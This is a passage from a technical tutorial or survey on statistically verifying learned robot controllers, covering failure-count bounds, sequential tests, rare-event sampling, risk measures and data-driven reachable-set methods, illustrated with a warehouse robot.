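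The controllers in this study adjust themselves by a fixed mathematical rule and aren't neural networks, but this matters little because the method uses only the labels. A bigger limitation is that the simulated systems were deterministic, so each condition always had the same label. The warehouse robot can pass on one run and fail on another from the same recorded start because floor grip varies, so the recorded variables have no sharp boundary between passing and failing.

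The 5.17% error rate also includes both harmless and dangerous mistakes. In a smaller test with two unknown parameters, the classifier mislabelled 2.58% of conditions, and half of these errors were unsafe conditions labelled safe. Penalizing such errors five times as heavily in training eliminated them but raised the total error to 9.50%. Quindlen and colleagues advise adding this penalty only after sampling has finished, because adding it earlier would pull the search away from the true boundary.

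When robustness values are available, *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers* (2021) describes a similar approach that models the margin itself and tests wherever the model is uncertain or has made poor predictions. Either kind of map helps engineers see where failures cluster, which a single counterexample doesn't show.

### Why searched runs cannot enter the bound

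A bound on the violation probability needs independent runs from the distribution that the bound describes. A search uses earlier results to choose each run and favours unusual conditions, so its runs do not meet this requirement. In the car study, random placement gave a usable estimate of the crash rate, but the same calculation on the best search's runs would give one crash in 89 scenes, about twice the real rate.

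Quindlen and colleagues saw a similar distortion when they estimated their classifier's error by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out some of the sampled runs and tests on them. In one example, the estimate rose as the search continued, although the true error was falling, because a growing share of the samples lay near the boundary, where classification is hardest. Estimates from a separate random set were accurate. In the four-number test, the estimated error was 5.15% and the true error was 5.17%.

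The bias can also make a controller look too safe. A search that gets stuck in a region without violations can produce 1,000 passing runs that are nearly identical. Re-running old failures after retraining is a good way to catch a fix that didn't work, but the results are weak evidence about the overall violation rate because the engineers have just trained the controller on those cases.

If the controller fails the final test and the engineers retrain it, the new version needs fresh runs, because the old ones have been used. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a wrong approval. Suppose a team submits 20 versions in turn, each with a true violation rate of 1%, to a test that wrongly approves such a controller 5% of the time. There is a 64% chance that at least one version is approved. The team can correct for this by dividing δ (here 5%) by 20, which raises the number of clean runs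 required per version from 299 to 597.

A search can support a probability bound if the checker makes an assumption about the system. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) derives a lower bound on the probability of satisfying a requirement by minimizing a robustness measure that is assumed to change at a limited rate. Because of this limit, the value at a tested point constrains the values at nearby points. This reasoning fails if the real system has a sudden jump, such as a controller that switches abruptly between passing on the left and on the right.

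### From a count to a bound

Let V be the frozen controller's violation probability and K the number of violations in N independent runs. The chance of seeing k violations or fewer is

P(K ≤ k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) Vⁱ (1 − V)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs fail. This chance falls as V rises. After observing k violations, the checker rules out every value of V that would make so low a count less likely than δ. The largest value left is the upper bound ε, which solves

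Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ

This is binomial tail inversion. The bound can be wrong only if the checker has ruled out the true V, which happens only when the count is unusually low. The probability of such a low count is less than δ.

With no violations, only the i = 0 term remains, so (1 − ε)ᴺ = δ and

N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

To show with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most ε, we need about 3/ε runs with no violations. The exact number is 299 for ε = 1% and 2,995 for ε = 0.1%. If 1,000 runs contain two violations, the 95% upper bound is about 0.63%, roughly three times the observed rate of 0.2%.

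Any method that uses only pass/fail labels needs at least 299 clean runs to show that V is at most 1%. With 298 runs, a controller that fails slightly more than 1% of the time can still pass them all with a probability just over the 5% limit.

Statistical software usually lists this calculation as the Clopper–Pearson interval. The standard 95% interval is two-sided and allows a 2.5% error probability on each side, so its upper limit falls to 1% only after 368 runs without a violation. The upper end of a 90% interval gives the one-sided 95% bound.

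If all 299 trips take place on one afternoon, with the same three people and the same dry floor, they amount to far fewer than 299 independent runs, as do repeats from a single start. The bound applies only to the conditions the runs came from. The same count also works when a "failure" means that a new state falls outside an estimated reachable set.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs so many more runs

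Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality instead:

P(V − K/N ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2Nε²)

Setting the right side to δ gives N = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²). Estimating the rate to within 0.01 on one side with 95% confidence therefore takes about 14,979 runs.

The 299 runs and the 14,979 runs serve different purposes. The larger number gives a margin of 0.01 whatever the violation rate is, including rates near 50%, where counts vary most from sample to sample. Counts vary much less near zero, where a good controller's rate lies, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for this. After 299 clean runs, its upper bound on V is still 7.1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million clean runs with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 2,995 with tail inversion.

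The gap in required runs is much smaller when the rate could be anything. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calculates that estimating a probability to within ±0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs with a Hoeffding-type bound and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson.

### Statistical model checking and its recent improvements

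The simplest form of statistical model checking is to sample runs, label each one as satisfying or violating the requirement, and bound the violation rate. Researchers originally developed the technique for models too large to search exhaustively, and many tools now automate it.

Some of those tools use statistics that don't support their stated confidence. For example, the textbook normal approximation puts the true failure rate within 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N) of the observed rate p̂. When p̂ is zero, the interval has zero width, so ten runs without a failure would imply that the controller never fails. Budde and colleagues surveyed existing tools and found that the default method guaranteed the stated confidence in five of the eight that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, but in only two of the ten that decide how many runs to collect.

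A second group of methods estimates the probability of every transition in a system with finitely many states, then computes the answer from those estimates. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) replaced Hoeffding's inequality with tighter intervals in such methods and skipped transitions that can't affect the answer, which cut the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude. The method in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) then needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best tools. These gains help checkers who build a finite model from data, but they won't shorten the warehouse robot's final test, which estimates a single probability and already uses a tight bound.

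### Stopping when the results look good

The bounds above hold when the checker fixes N in advance. Suppose a team wants to show that V is at most 1% and plans 299 runs. It sees one violation, so it continues to 473 runs, the number at which one violation is acceptable. If there is a second violation by then, it continues to 628, where two are acceptable. Each test is valid by itself, but a controller that fails 1% of the time has a 9.3% chance of passing one of the three, almost double the 5% that the team would report.

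Checking a confidence interval repeatedly as data arrive raises the chance that at least one interval excludes the true value. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for the usual intervals designed for a fixed sample size, in some cases this will eventually happen with probability one if the checking continues. They also found that several published methods apply their overall confidence level to each check separately, which invalidates their correctness proofs.

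A sequential test is designed to allow for repeated looks at the results. A simple one for the claim that V is below 1% starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 0.998/0.99 (about 1.008) after each pass and by 0.002/0.01 (0.2) after each violation. The score measures how much better a rate of 0.2% explains the results than a rate of 1% does. The test accepts the claim if the score ever reaches 20.

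If V is really 1% or more, the score doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the checker looks. This is one side of Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The full test adds a lower threshold so it can also reject a bad controller early.

| Violations so far | Runs needed with N fixed in advance | Runs needed with the sequential test |
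|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |

Being able to stop at any time requires about a quarter more runs here. The checker must also choose the alternative rate of 0.2% before testing. A controller with a true rate of 0.8% meets the 1% limit, but its score will usually shrink towards zero and the test may never accept it. Kueffner and colleagues instead update the alternative rate from the runs seen so far.

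An upper bound that stays valid at every sample size can be looser than one computed for a fixed sample size. For software agents, *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports an upper limit of 19.2% on one error rate, compared with 6.6% from the same data when the sample size is fixed. Sequential tests can still save many trials when a difference is large. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) uses them to compare two robot policies, with fewer trials when the comparison is easy, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this to scores that aren't just pass or fail.

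### When violations are very rare

Showing that at most one trip in a million violates φ takes about 3 million runs without a violation. At 20 seconds each, that is almost two years of continuous driving. Rare-event methods try to show this with fewer runs by testing dangerous situations more often.

Importance sampling changes how often rare situations occur in testing and corrects the estimate for that change. If x follows the distribution p in real use and q in the test, each violation has weight p(x)/q(x). Suppose that on one warehouse trip in 1,000, a person steps out from behind a shelf. A tester simulates 1,000 trips and makes this happen in half of them. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of them violate the requirement φ and no ordinary run does, the estimated violation rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.01%. Plain sampling would need about 500,000 runs to produce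 50 violations.

The estimate depends on the figure of one in 1,000. If people step out on one trip in 200, the true rate is five times the estimate. The estimate is also not an upper bound. None of the 500 ordinary runs had a violation, but by tail inversion this only limits the violation rate on ordinary trips to about 0.6%, which is 60 times the estimate. To bring the overall bound near 0.01%, the tester needs tens of thousands of ordinary runs or a reason from outside the data to believe that ordinary trips are safe.

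Usually nobody knows in advance which situations are dangerous. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes a method that uses a surrogate to find a failure-prone region, then samples that region more heavily to derive a PAC bound. Drawing a share α of the runs from the original distribution keeps every weight at or below 1/α, which limits how much a single unexpected failure can affect the result. Common adaptive methods use thin-tailed sampling distributions, which become unstable when the failure probability is very small, so Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, mix in a distribution with a heavier tail.

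Importance splitting keeps the original distribution. The simulator saves any run that comes within, say, 2 m of a person and restarts several copies from that point. It does the same with copies that reach 1 m. If one run in ten reaches 2 m, one in ten of those reaches 1 m, and one in ten of those violates the 0.5 m rule, the violation rate is one in 1,000. The simulator must be able to restart from a saved state, and chance must still affect what happens next. The method also needs useful intermediate levels, and its efficiency depends strongly on where they lie, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026). If a neural controller fails suddenly because it misreads one image, the distance to the nearest person gives little warning and splitting helps little.

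### Measuring how bad the worst runs are

A violation rate counts a pass at 0.49 m the same as a collision. Risk measures also describe severity, using the robustness values. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) negate each run's robustness, so positive values are violations. The value-at-risk (VaR) at level 90% is the value that 90% of runs don't exceed. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is roughly the average value for the worst 10% of runs.

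Bounds on both VaR and CVaR must allow for limited data. For VaR, Cleaveland and colleagues use a higher percentile of the observed costs than the one they want to bound. With 50,000 runs and 95% confidence, their formula uses roughly the 91.6th percentile to bound the 90th. With 300 runs, the number they collected from a slow physics simulator of an underwater vehicle, the required percentile exceeds 100, so the formula gives no finite bound. Binomial tail inversion does give one, by counting how many runs could exceed the true 90th percentile. With 300 runs, the 21st-highest cost is a valid upper bound at the same confidence. Bounding CVaR also requires a known limit on the cost, because a rare run missing from the data could otherwise be costly enough to make the true CVaR far higher than the estimate.

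The main experiment used six neural controllers for a small racing car that must drive down a hallway and around a corner without hitting the walls. The car senses the walls with lidar, a laser range sensor. Cleaveland and colleagues simulated 50,000 runs per controller with each of three lidar models: the clean one used in training, one that lost five of its 21 beams, and a neural model trained on real lidar readings. All six controllers had a negative VaR with the clean model and a positive VaR with the other two.

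The controllers' ranking also changed. Controller 1 had the lowest VaR with clean lidar (−0.091) and the highest with the model of real readings (0.122). Controller 6 went from second-highest (−0.050) to lowest (0.055). A team that chose the controller with the lowest VaR in the clean simulation would have picked the worst of the six for the more realistic sensor.

With missing beams, controller 4 had the lowest VaR of all six controllers, but two others had a lower CVaR, so its worst runs were worse than theirs. This was a useful warning, because its VaR was only fourth-best with the model of real readings.

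At a level of 90%, the VaR can be negative even if almost one run in ten ends in a crash. Checking for a violation rate below 0.1% would require a level of 99.9%, which again takes at least 2,995 runs.

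## Estimating the reachable set from recorded runs

Counting failures gives a bound for one requirement, chosen in advance. Suppose the warehouse's operators later tape off part of the floor for a repair crew and want to know how likely the robot is to cross that area. They can answer this using a reachable set estimated from the old runs, because the set describes where the robot goes.

Most methods for estimating a reachable set fit a set to some of the recorded runs, then bound the probability that a new run leaves it. They differ in the shape of the set and in whether the runs used to fit it can also be used to compute the bound.

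### From a set to a verdict

Let S be an estimated reach tube and V(S) the probability that a new run leaves it at some time up to the horizon. Suppose the checker has shown, with confidence 1−δ, that V(S) ≤ ε. If S doesn't overlap the unsafe region, a run can enter that region only by leaving S, so the violation probability is at most ε, with the same confidence.

If S overlaps the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive. A fitted set usually includes some states that no run reaches, so runs might visit the overlap often or never. The checker can try a tighter shape, but a shape chosen after seeing the test results has to be tested on new runs.

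A reachable set estimated for one moment supports claims about that moment only. A robot that is clear of the taped area at second 20 may have crossed it at second 12, so checking that it stays out of the area requires a reachable tube, which covers the whole time interval. For docking, one moment is enough if the whole estimated set lies inside the dock.

### Choosing a shape

Boxes and ellipses are the simplest shapes, but they fit poorly when the true reachable set bends or splits. If the robot passes a pillar sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, any box around its recorded positions also contains the pillar. The collision check will then be inconclusive however many runs there are.

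*Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability* (Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak, 2024) uses two more flexible shapes. The first consists of every grid cell that contains a sample. The second is built by placing a few bell-shaped bumps over the samples and keeping all states where the sum of the bumps is at least a threshold. Neighbouring bumps can merge into a bent shape or form separate pieces.

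Another option is the Christoffel function, which needs only some matrix algebra. Let v(x) list all products of the state variables up to a chosen degree. For two variables and degree 2, these are 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². From N sampled states, the checker computes

M = (1/N) Σᵢ v(xᵢ) v(xᵢ)ᵀ

Q(x) = v(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ v(x)

Q, the inverse Christoffel function, is small where samples are dense and grows quickly away from them. The estimated set contains every state x where Q(x) is at most the largest value of Q among the samples. With degree 1 the set is an ellipse, and higher degrees let it follow bends and gaps.

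The number of products grows quickly with the number of state variables. At degree 10, two variables give 66 products and six give 8,008, and M can be inverted only if there are at least as many samples as products. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* replaces the polynomial with a diffusion model, the type of generative network used in many image generators, and reports that this scales to more state variables than grids and polynomials can handle.

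### Scenario optimization and its support scenarios

A set that the checker has stretched to contain 1,000 samples will of course contain all 1,000, so that fact alone proves little about the next run. Scenario optimization still gets a bound from the same samples. It finds the smallest set in a chosen family that contains them all:

minimize Vol(S_θ) subject to xᵢ ∈ S_θ for i = 1, …, N

Here θ is the adjustable numbers, such as the widths of the bumps, and Vol is the set's volume or a stand-in for it. A support scenario is a sample whose removal would change the solution. The smallest rectangle around points on a floor usually has four, one touching each side. If there are 1,000 points, the other 996 don't affect the rectangle, so they are almost as informative as new test samples.

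With s support scenarios among N samples, the bound is

ε = 1 − ( δ / (N · C(N, s)) )^(1/(N−s))

Researchers call this wait-and-judge, because the checker can compute ε only after solving the problem and counting the support scenarios. In an example with two bumps, Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak used 1,000 samples and δ = 10⁻⁹ and counted 19 support scenarios. The formula gives ε = 0.115 for that count (they print 0.118, the value for 20). Over 100 repetitions the count ranged from 5 to 24. Because the count varies, extra data doesn't always tighten the bound, which was 0.033 with 2,000 samples and 0.035 with 3,000.

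For the bump shape, finding the support scenarios requires removing each sample in turn and solving the whole problem again, which means 3,000 extra optimizations for 3,000 samples.

### The holdout method

The holdout method fits the set to some of the runs and tests it on the rest. The checker counts how many holdout runs leave the set and converts the count into ε by binomial tail inversion, as it does for failures. The method works for any shape, including one that a neural network produces, because the bound treats the set as fixed.

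In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) compared the holdout method with wait-and-judge on two simulated systems. One is a Duffing oscillator with two state variables, which moves chaotically at the settings they chose, and the other is a quadrotor with six. For each system, they used 3,000 sampled end states, fitted the bump shape and set δ = 10⁻⁹.

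| Samples for fitting / holdout | ε, Duffing oscillator | ε, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 2,990 | 0.776 | 0.765 |
| 100 / 2,900 | 0.089 | 0.120 |
| 1,000 / 2,000 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 2,000 / 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| 2,900 / 100 | 0.214 | 0.187 |
| 2,990 / 10 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| Wait-and-judge on all 3,000 | 0.035 | 0.051 |

On the oscillator, the holdout method took 10 to 15 seconds and wait-and-judge took about 22 minutes. On the quadrotor, the holdout method took 35 to 50 seconds and wait-and-judge took about 5.5 hours. The sets were about the same size, so the tighter bounds didn't come from larger sets.

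At one end of the table, ten samples are too few to outline the reachable set, so most new states fall outside the estimate. At the other end, the estimate may be excellent, but there are only ten holdout samples, and even if all of them fall inside it, that guarantees little at such high confidence.

Picking the best split after seeing all the results is a form of repeated testing, which can be corrected for by multiplying δ by the nine splits tried. The correction has little effect here, where δ = 10⁻⁹, but it would matter at δ = 0.05. An even split fixed in advance needs no correction and still beats wait-and-judge on both systems.

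Most of the remaining ε comes from the very high confidence level. For the even split on the oscillator, ε = 0.018 corresponds to two misses among 1,500 holdout samples. At 95% confidence, the same two misses would give an ε of about 0.004.

Neither system had a learned controller. The oscillator had no controller, and the quadrotor's thrust and angle commands were constant during each run. The bounds don't depend on whether the controller is learned, but the size and quality of the fitted sets could be quite different for a neural policy that switches abruptly between behaviours.

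The same method works for tubes if a run counts as a miss whenever it leaves the tube at any step. For a simple two-variable linear system, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues fitted a tube to 1,500 runs and tested it on another 1,500. Of the test runs, 138 left the tube, which gave ε = 0.144. Because a run can leave the tube at any step, a tube with a low miss rate at each step can still have a high miss rate over whole runs.

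### Pick-to-Learn

Holding out half the runs is easy in a simulator. It hurts when each run takes an afternoon with a real robot. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* describes a way to use every run for both fitting and testing without solving the problem again for each sample. It wraps around any fitting method:

1. Start with a rough set, fitted to a small share of the samples.
2. Find the unused sample that lies furthest outside the set.
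3. Add it to the list of picked samples and refit.
4. Stop when all unused samples are inside.

The unused samples had no part in shaping the final set, yet they all lie inside it. The fewer samples the algorithm picks, the stronger this evidence is. If it picks k of N samples, ε is the solution of

(δ/N) Σₘ₌ₖᴺ⁻¹ [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] (1 − ε)^−(N−m) = 1

The researchers tried this on the Duffing oscillator with 2,000 samples, δ = 0.01 and Christoffel sets of degree 10. They used 200 samples for the starting set. The average bound was 0.034, which by the formula corresponds to picking roughly 37 of the other 1,800. They then tuned conformal prediction and the holdout method to reach about the same bound, trying nine splits of the data for each and keeping the best. The averages over 2,000 repetitions were:

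| Method | Volume of the set | Share of new states outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 0.362 | 0.7% |
| Conformal prediction | 0.410 | 2.3% |
| Holdout | 0.405 | 2.7% |

Pick-to-Learn produced a smaller set that also missed fewer new states, but its bound was looser, at almost five times the actual miss rate. The holdout bound was only about a quarter above its own set's miss rate. If new samples are easy to collect, it makes sense to fit the set with Pick-to-Learn and test it on fresh data. For example, 14 misses in 2,000 fresh samples would bound the miss rate at about 1.3% with the same 99% confidence, compared with 3.4% from Pick-to-Learn alone.

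### Conformal prediction, on average and with confidence

The holdout method measures the miss rate of a fixed set, whereas conformal prediction resizes the set to meet a target miss rate. The checker scores each calibration run by how badly it fits, using, for example, the largest value of Q along the run or the largest error in a surrogate's predictions. The final set includes everything with a score up to some threshold.

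Suppose there are 99 calibration runs and the threshold is the largest of their scores. A new run from the same distribution is the 100th, and each of the 100 is equally likely to have the highest score. So the new run exceeds the threshold with probability 1/100, and the set covers 99% of new runs on average.

That average is over all the calibration sets the checker might have collected. A particular set of 99 runs may contain no difficult ones, which makes the threshold too low. The estimated reachable set covers less than 99% of new runs whenever all 99 scores come from the easiest 99% of runs, which happens with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%.

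A PAC guarantee limits that share. If the threshold is still the largest score, being 95% confident of at least 99% coverage requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so the checker needs n = 299 calibration runs. With only 99 runs, it can guarantee 97% coverage at the same confidence.

With more data, the threshold no longer has to be the largest score. With 1,000 calibration scores, the threshold is the tenth largest for the marginal guarantee and the fifth largest for the PAC guarantee. The PAC set is slightly bigger, but this seems acceptable because its guarantee is about the data set the checker actually has.

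### One score per run

The choice of score has an even larger effect on the number of runs needed. For example, a surrogate might predict the warehouse robot's distance to the nearest person at each of 200 steps. We could calibrate a separate error margin for each step. Limiting the chance that any margin fails during the run to 1% then allows each margin a 0.005% chance of failure. The marginal guarantee needs at least 19,999 calibration runs, because with fewer, even the largest observed error is too low a threshold.

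Alternatively, the checker can score each run by its largest error over all 200 steps. This requires only one threshold, and 99 runs are enough.

The difference is even greater for PAC guarantees. Splitting both the 1% error and the 5% chance of a bad calibration set across 200 steps would take about 166,000 runs, compared with 299 for one score per run. Splitting is valid but wasteful, because it allows for each step failing in different runs. A run with a large error at one step usually has large errors at the neighbouring steps too.

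Hashemi, Qin and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, split the budget further. They train a neural network to predict a whole run from its starting state, compute the set of all its predictions for the allowed starting states, and widen that set by a separate conformal margin for each variable at each step. For the warehouse robot's four recorded variables, this would require 800 margins and at least 79,999 calibration runs. They chose separate margins because it makes little sense to combine an error in metres with one in metres per second, and they acknowledge that the result can be conservative for long runs or many variables. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025), a follow-up, uses principal component analysis, which replaces correlated variables with uncorrelated combinations of them, to make the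 approach scale better.

Dividing each error by its typical size makes errors in different units comparable without requiring more runs. An error of 0.2 m where 0.1 m is typical then counts the same as an error of 0.4 m/s where 0.2 m/s is typical. The typical sizes have to come from the training runs so that the calibration runs are used only for calibration.

### What the 2026 comparison recommends

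The PAC versions of these methods give the same result when the set's shape is fixed and only its size can change. Scenario optimization can then discard the k worst-fitting of N samples and shrink the set around the rest. The bound on the smaller set's miss rate is the one that binomial tail inversion gives for k failures in N runs. Conformal prediction with a PAC guarantee leads to the same threshold.

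In a 2026 comparison of the methods, Dietrich and colleagues found that Lin and Bansal, in a 2024 paper on neural reachable tubes, counted the runs outside a set and then used that count to choose the conformal error rate. This is invalid because the conformal guarantee only holds for an error rate chosen before looking at the calibration data. A valid correction divides δ among all possible counts, which loosens the bound. On the Duffing oscillator with δ = 10⁻⁹, 1,500 test samples gave an average bound of 0.0226 with the holdout method and 0.0280 with corrected conformal prediction. With 15,000 samples, the bounds were 0.0073 and 0.0084.

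Another of their experiments started with an ellipse that already contained nearly all of the reachable states, a target miss rate of 5%, and 1,047 calibration samples. Conformal prediction cut the ellipse's volume by 3.2, from about 19.5, because it adjusts the set to match the target even if the original set had a lower miss rate. Scenario optimization discarded only six samples and cut the volume by 0.2. Part of that difference comes from an approximate formula for the number of samples to discard. The exact binomial formula would have allowed 15.

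Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method for a tight bound on an existing set, and scenario optimization for choosing the set and its bound together. They consider conformal prediction useful for repairing a poor set, but they prefer scenario optimization with discarding for PAC guarantees and say it needs fewer samples.

The advice about the holdout method is sound whenever the checker is willing to use the set as it is. The objection to conformal prediction applies mainly to its marginal threshold. The calculated requirement of 72,347 samples is for keeping coverage within half a percentage point of 95%. A checker who only needs coverage of at least 95% can use the PAC threshold, which works from 405 samples even at δ = 10⁻⁹, and from 59 at δ = 0.05.

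### Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* presents a surrogate method, CDDR, that uses this PAC threshold. Its latest version works as follows:

1. Split the recorded runs into training runs and calibration runs.
2. Fit a linear model to the training runs by least squares. It predicts the next state from the current state and the control input.
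3. For each calibration run, start the model in the run's true initial state, feed it the recorded inputs and let it predict all later states without correction.
4. Divide each prediction error by the standard deviation of that error in the training runs. The run's score is the largest result over all variables and steps.
5. Sort the scores and take the PAC threshold q. With 100 calibration runs and ε = δ = 0.05, this is the second-largest score.
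6. Use the model to compute every state reachable from the allowed starts under the allowed inputs, then widen the set at each step by q standard deviations.

The first version calibrated each step separately, scoring the error of one-step predictions and dividing both ε and δ by the number of steps. For a five-step horizon with ε = δ = 0.05, it requires at least 459 calibration runs, while the new version requires 59 for a horizon of any length. The new version also produces smaller sets, because one-step errors add a new margin to the set at each step. Using one-step errors in the new version would make the final set 11 times larger by volume. In a test where one variable was much noisier than the others, skipping the division by standard deviations would make the final set 554 times larger.

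The researchers checked the guarantee by repeating the calibration 1,000 times on a simulated linear system with five state variables. Fewer than 95% of new runs scored below the PAC threshold in 3.7% of the repetitions, within the 5% allowed. With the marginal threshold, this happened in 44.2% of the repetitions. With 100 calibration runs, the final PAC set was 27% larger than the marginal one, but with 5,000 it was only 3% larger.

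They also tested what happens when new runs differ from the calibration runs, and compared CDDR with two methods that calibrate on the states themselves. One measures how far states lie outside the model's predicted set, and the other scales a box around the recorded states without using a model. All three had a target of 95%.

| New runs | CDDR | Distance from the predicted set | Box around recorded states |
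|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the calibration runs | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starts only at corners of the allowed region | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Feedback controller instead of random inputs | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner starts with constant extreme inputs | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The methods that calibrate on states depend on where the runs usually go, so they fail when runs go elsewhere. CDDR calibrates on the model's error, which is mostly noise if the model is accurate and hardly depends on where a run starts or on the controller. However, its final set is about six times larger than those of the other two methods.

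The basic guarantee does not include this robustness, and the test was favourable because the true system was linear, like the model. For linear systems, the paper proves that coverage still holds when the starting states or controller change if the checker raises the threshold from q to q + 2ρ, where ρ bounds the effect of the model's error over all allowed starting states and inputs. The paper does not yet give a way to compute ρ from data.

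For nonlinear systems, CDDR fits a separate linear model at each time step. On a two-variable system with a square-root term, its sets contained 99.96% of new runs. A single linear model gave a final set 2.8 times larger, or 67 times larger when the nonlinear term was five times stronger.

The sets allow every permitted input at every step, which is a more basic limitation for checking a learned controller. The warehouse robot's policy brakes when someone is close, but the set also includes the states the robot would reach by accelerating, so the set will probably overlap the unsafe region even if the policy is very safe. This also explains why coverage in the table is close to 100% when the target was 95%. A surrogate of the whole closed loop, such as the network Hashemi and colleagues train, avoids this problem but has to be recalibrated with new runs whenever the controller changes.

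### Bounding the time spent in danger

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, fit a polynomial in time, and sometimes also in the starting state, with a band around it. They find the coefficients that give the narrowest band, of half-width ξ, containing all the recorded values. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. They assume the recorded data are noise-free.

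If the band does not overlap the unsafe region for any starting state or time, then for all but a fraction ε₂ of starting states, the system spends at most a fraction ε₁ of the time in the unsafe region. These bounds come from randomly sampling starting states and times.

One example has 101 state variables, but the requirement concerns only one. With 271 starts, 271 moments and a quadratic curve, ξ was 0.36 and the band did not overlap the unsafe region. Therefore, at least 80% of starts lead to runs that spend no more than 0.4 of their 2 seconds in that region. The number of state variables hardly matters because the curve depends only on time and describes a single output.

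Xue and colleagues suggest the method for systems that can tolerate some exposure, such as a solar-powered vehicle that may drive through shade for a while. It is a poor fit for the warehouse robot's distance rule because, even with ε₁ at 1%, a 20-second run could include 0.2 seconds within half a metre of someone, which is long enough for a collision. Treating each run as a single sample, and counting it as a miss if it leaves the band at any step, avoids this problem.

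Their last example, a predator-prey model, shows why it can help to separate fitting from testing. A polynomial in time and starting state has 35 coefficients. Fitting the coefficients and the band together required 1,181 starting states and 1,181 moments, which made the linear program so large that it hadn't finished after two hours. They then fitted the coefficients to 50 starting states and 50 moments, and used 481 of each to find the width of the band. This took under five minutes and gave ξ = 1.49. A similar polynomial that ignored the starting state had a band 17 times wider.

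### When a set is worth the extra work

For one fixed unsafe region, counting the runs that enter it is simpler than estimating a reachable set and never gives a worse bound. If the set does not overlap the region, every run that enters the region also leaves the set, so the number of runs that leave the set is at least as large. In the tube example above, 138 of the 1,500 holdout runs left the tube. If none of them had entered the unsafe region, the failure count would have been zero, and the bound would have been 1.4% instead of 14.4%.

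Counting is still practical for several regions. To bound the failure rate at 1% for each of 100 regions chosen in advance, with 95% confidence that all the bounds hold, the checker divides δ by 100 and needs 757 runs without a failure, about two and a half times as many as for one region.

An estimated reachable set is most useful when people choose the regions to check after seeing the data. Suppose the warehouse's operators look at the log and put the repair crew where no recorded run has passed. The usual bound doesn't apply to that area, because they chose it for its count of zero. A tube that the checker fitted and tested beforehand gives a bound that covers every region outside the tube at once, so it holds however the operators choose among those regions.

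The new region must not change how the robot behaves. Tape on the floor probably won't change it if the robot's sensors can't detect the tape. A new rack would block the robot's path and its view, so the old runs would no longer describe the closed loop.

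## Checking temporal logic formulas with measured margins

A reach tube that stays clear of people verifies the distance part of the warehouse robot's requirement φ, but a pass doesn't show by how much the robot keeps its distance. Robustness measures this margin, and it works for the docking deadline too. To bound the robustness of new runs, a checker can calibrate it directly on held-out runs, evaluate the formula on a whole reach tube, or propagate sets of states through a surrogate.

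### Calibrating robustness directly

The simplest approach uses robustness as the score in conformal prediction. The rule that Lindemann and colleagues give for K held-out runs and a target miss rate ε amounts to three steps:

1. Compute the formula's robustness on each run.
2. Sort the values from lowest to highest.
3. Take the j-th lowest value, where j is (K + 1)ε rounded down.

On average over calibration sets, a new run has at least this robustness with probability 1 − ε or more. If j is zero, there are too few runs for the target probability, and the method gives no bound.

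Suppose ten runs of the warehouse robot have these margins for the distance rule, in metres:

0.12, 0.19, 0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.34, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.66

All ten runs pass. A new run's margin is below 0.12 m with probability 1/11, on average over calibration sets. Binomial tail inversion gives the coverage that holds with 95% confidence for these ten runs.

| Lower bound on the margin | Coverage on average | Coverage with 95% confidence |
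|---|---|---|
| 0.12 m (lowest value) | 90.9% | 74.1% |
| 0.19 m (second lowest) | 81.8% | 60.6% |
| 0.23 m (third lowest) | 72.7% | 49.3% |

Ten runs can't support 95% coverage. That takes 19 runs on average over calibration sets, or 59 with 95% confidence.

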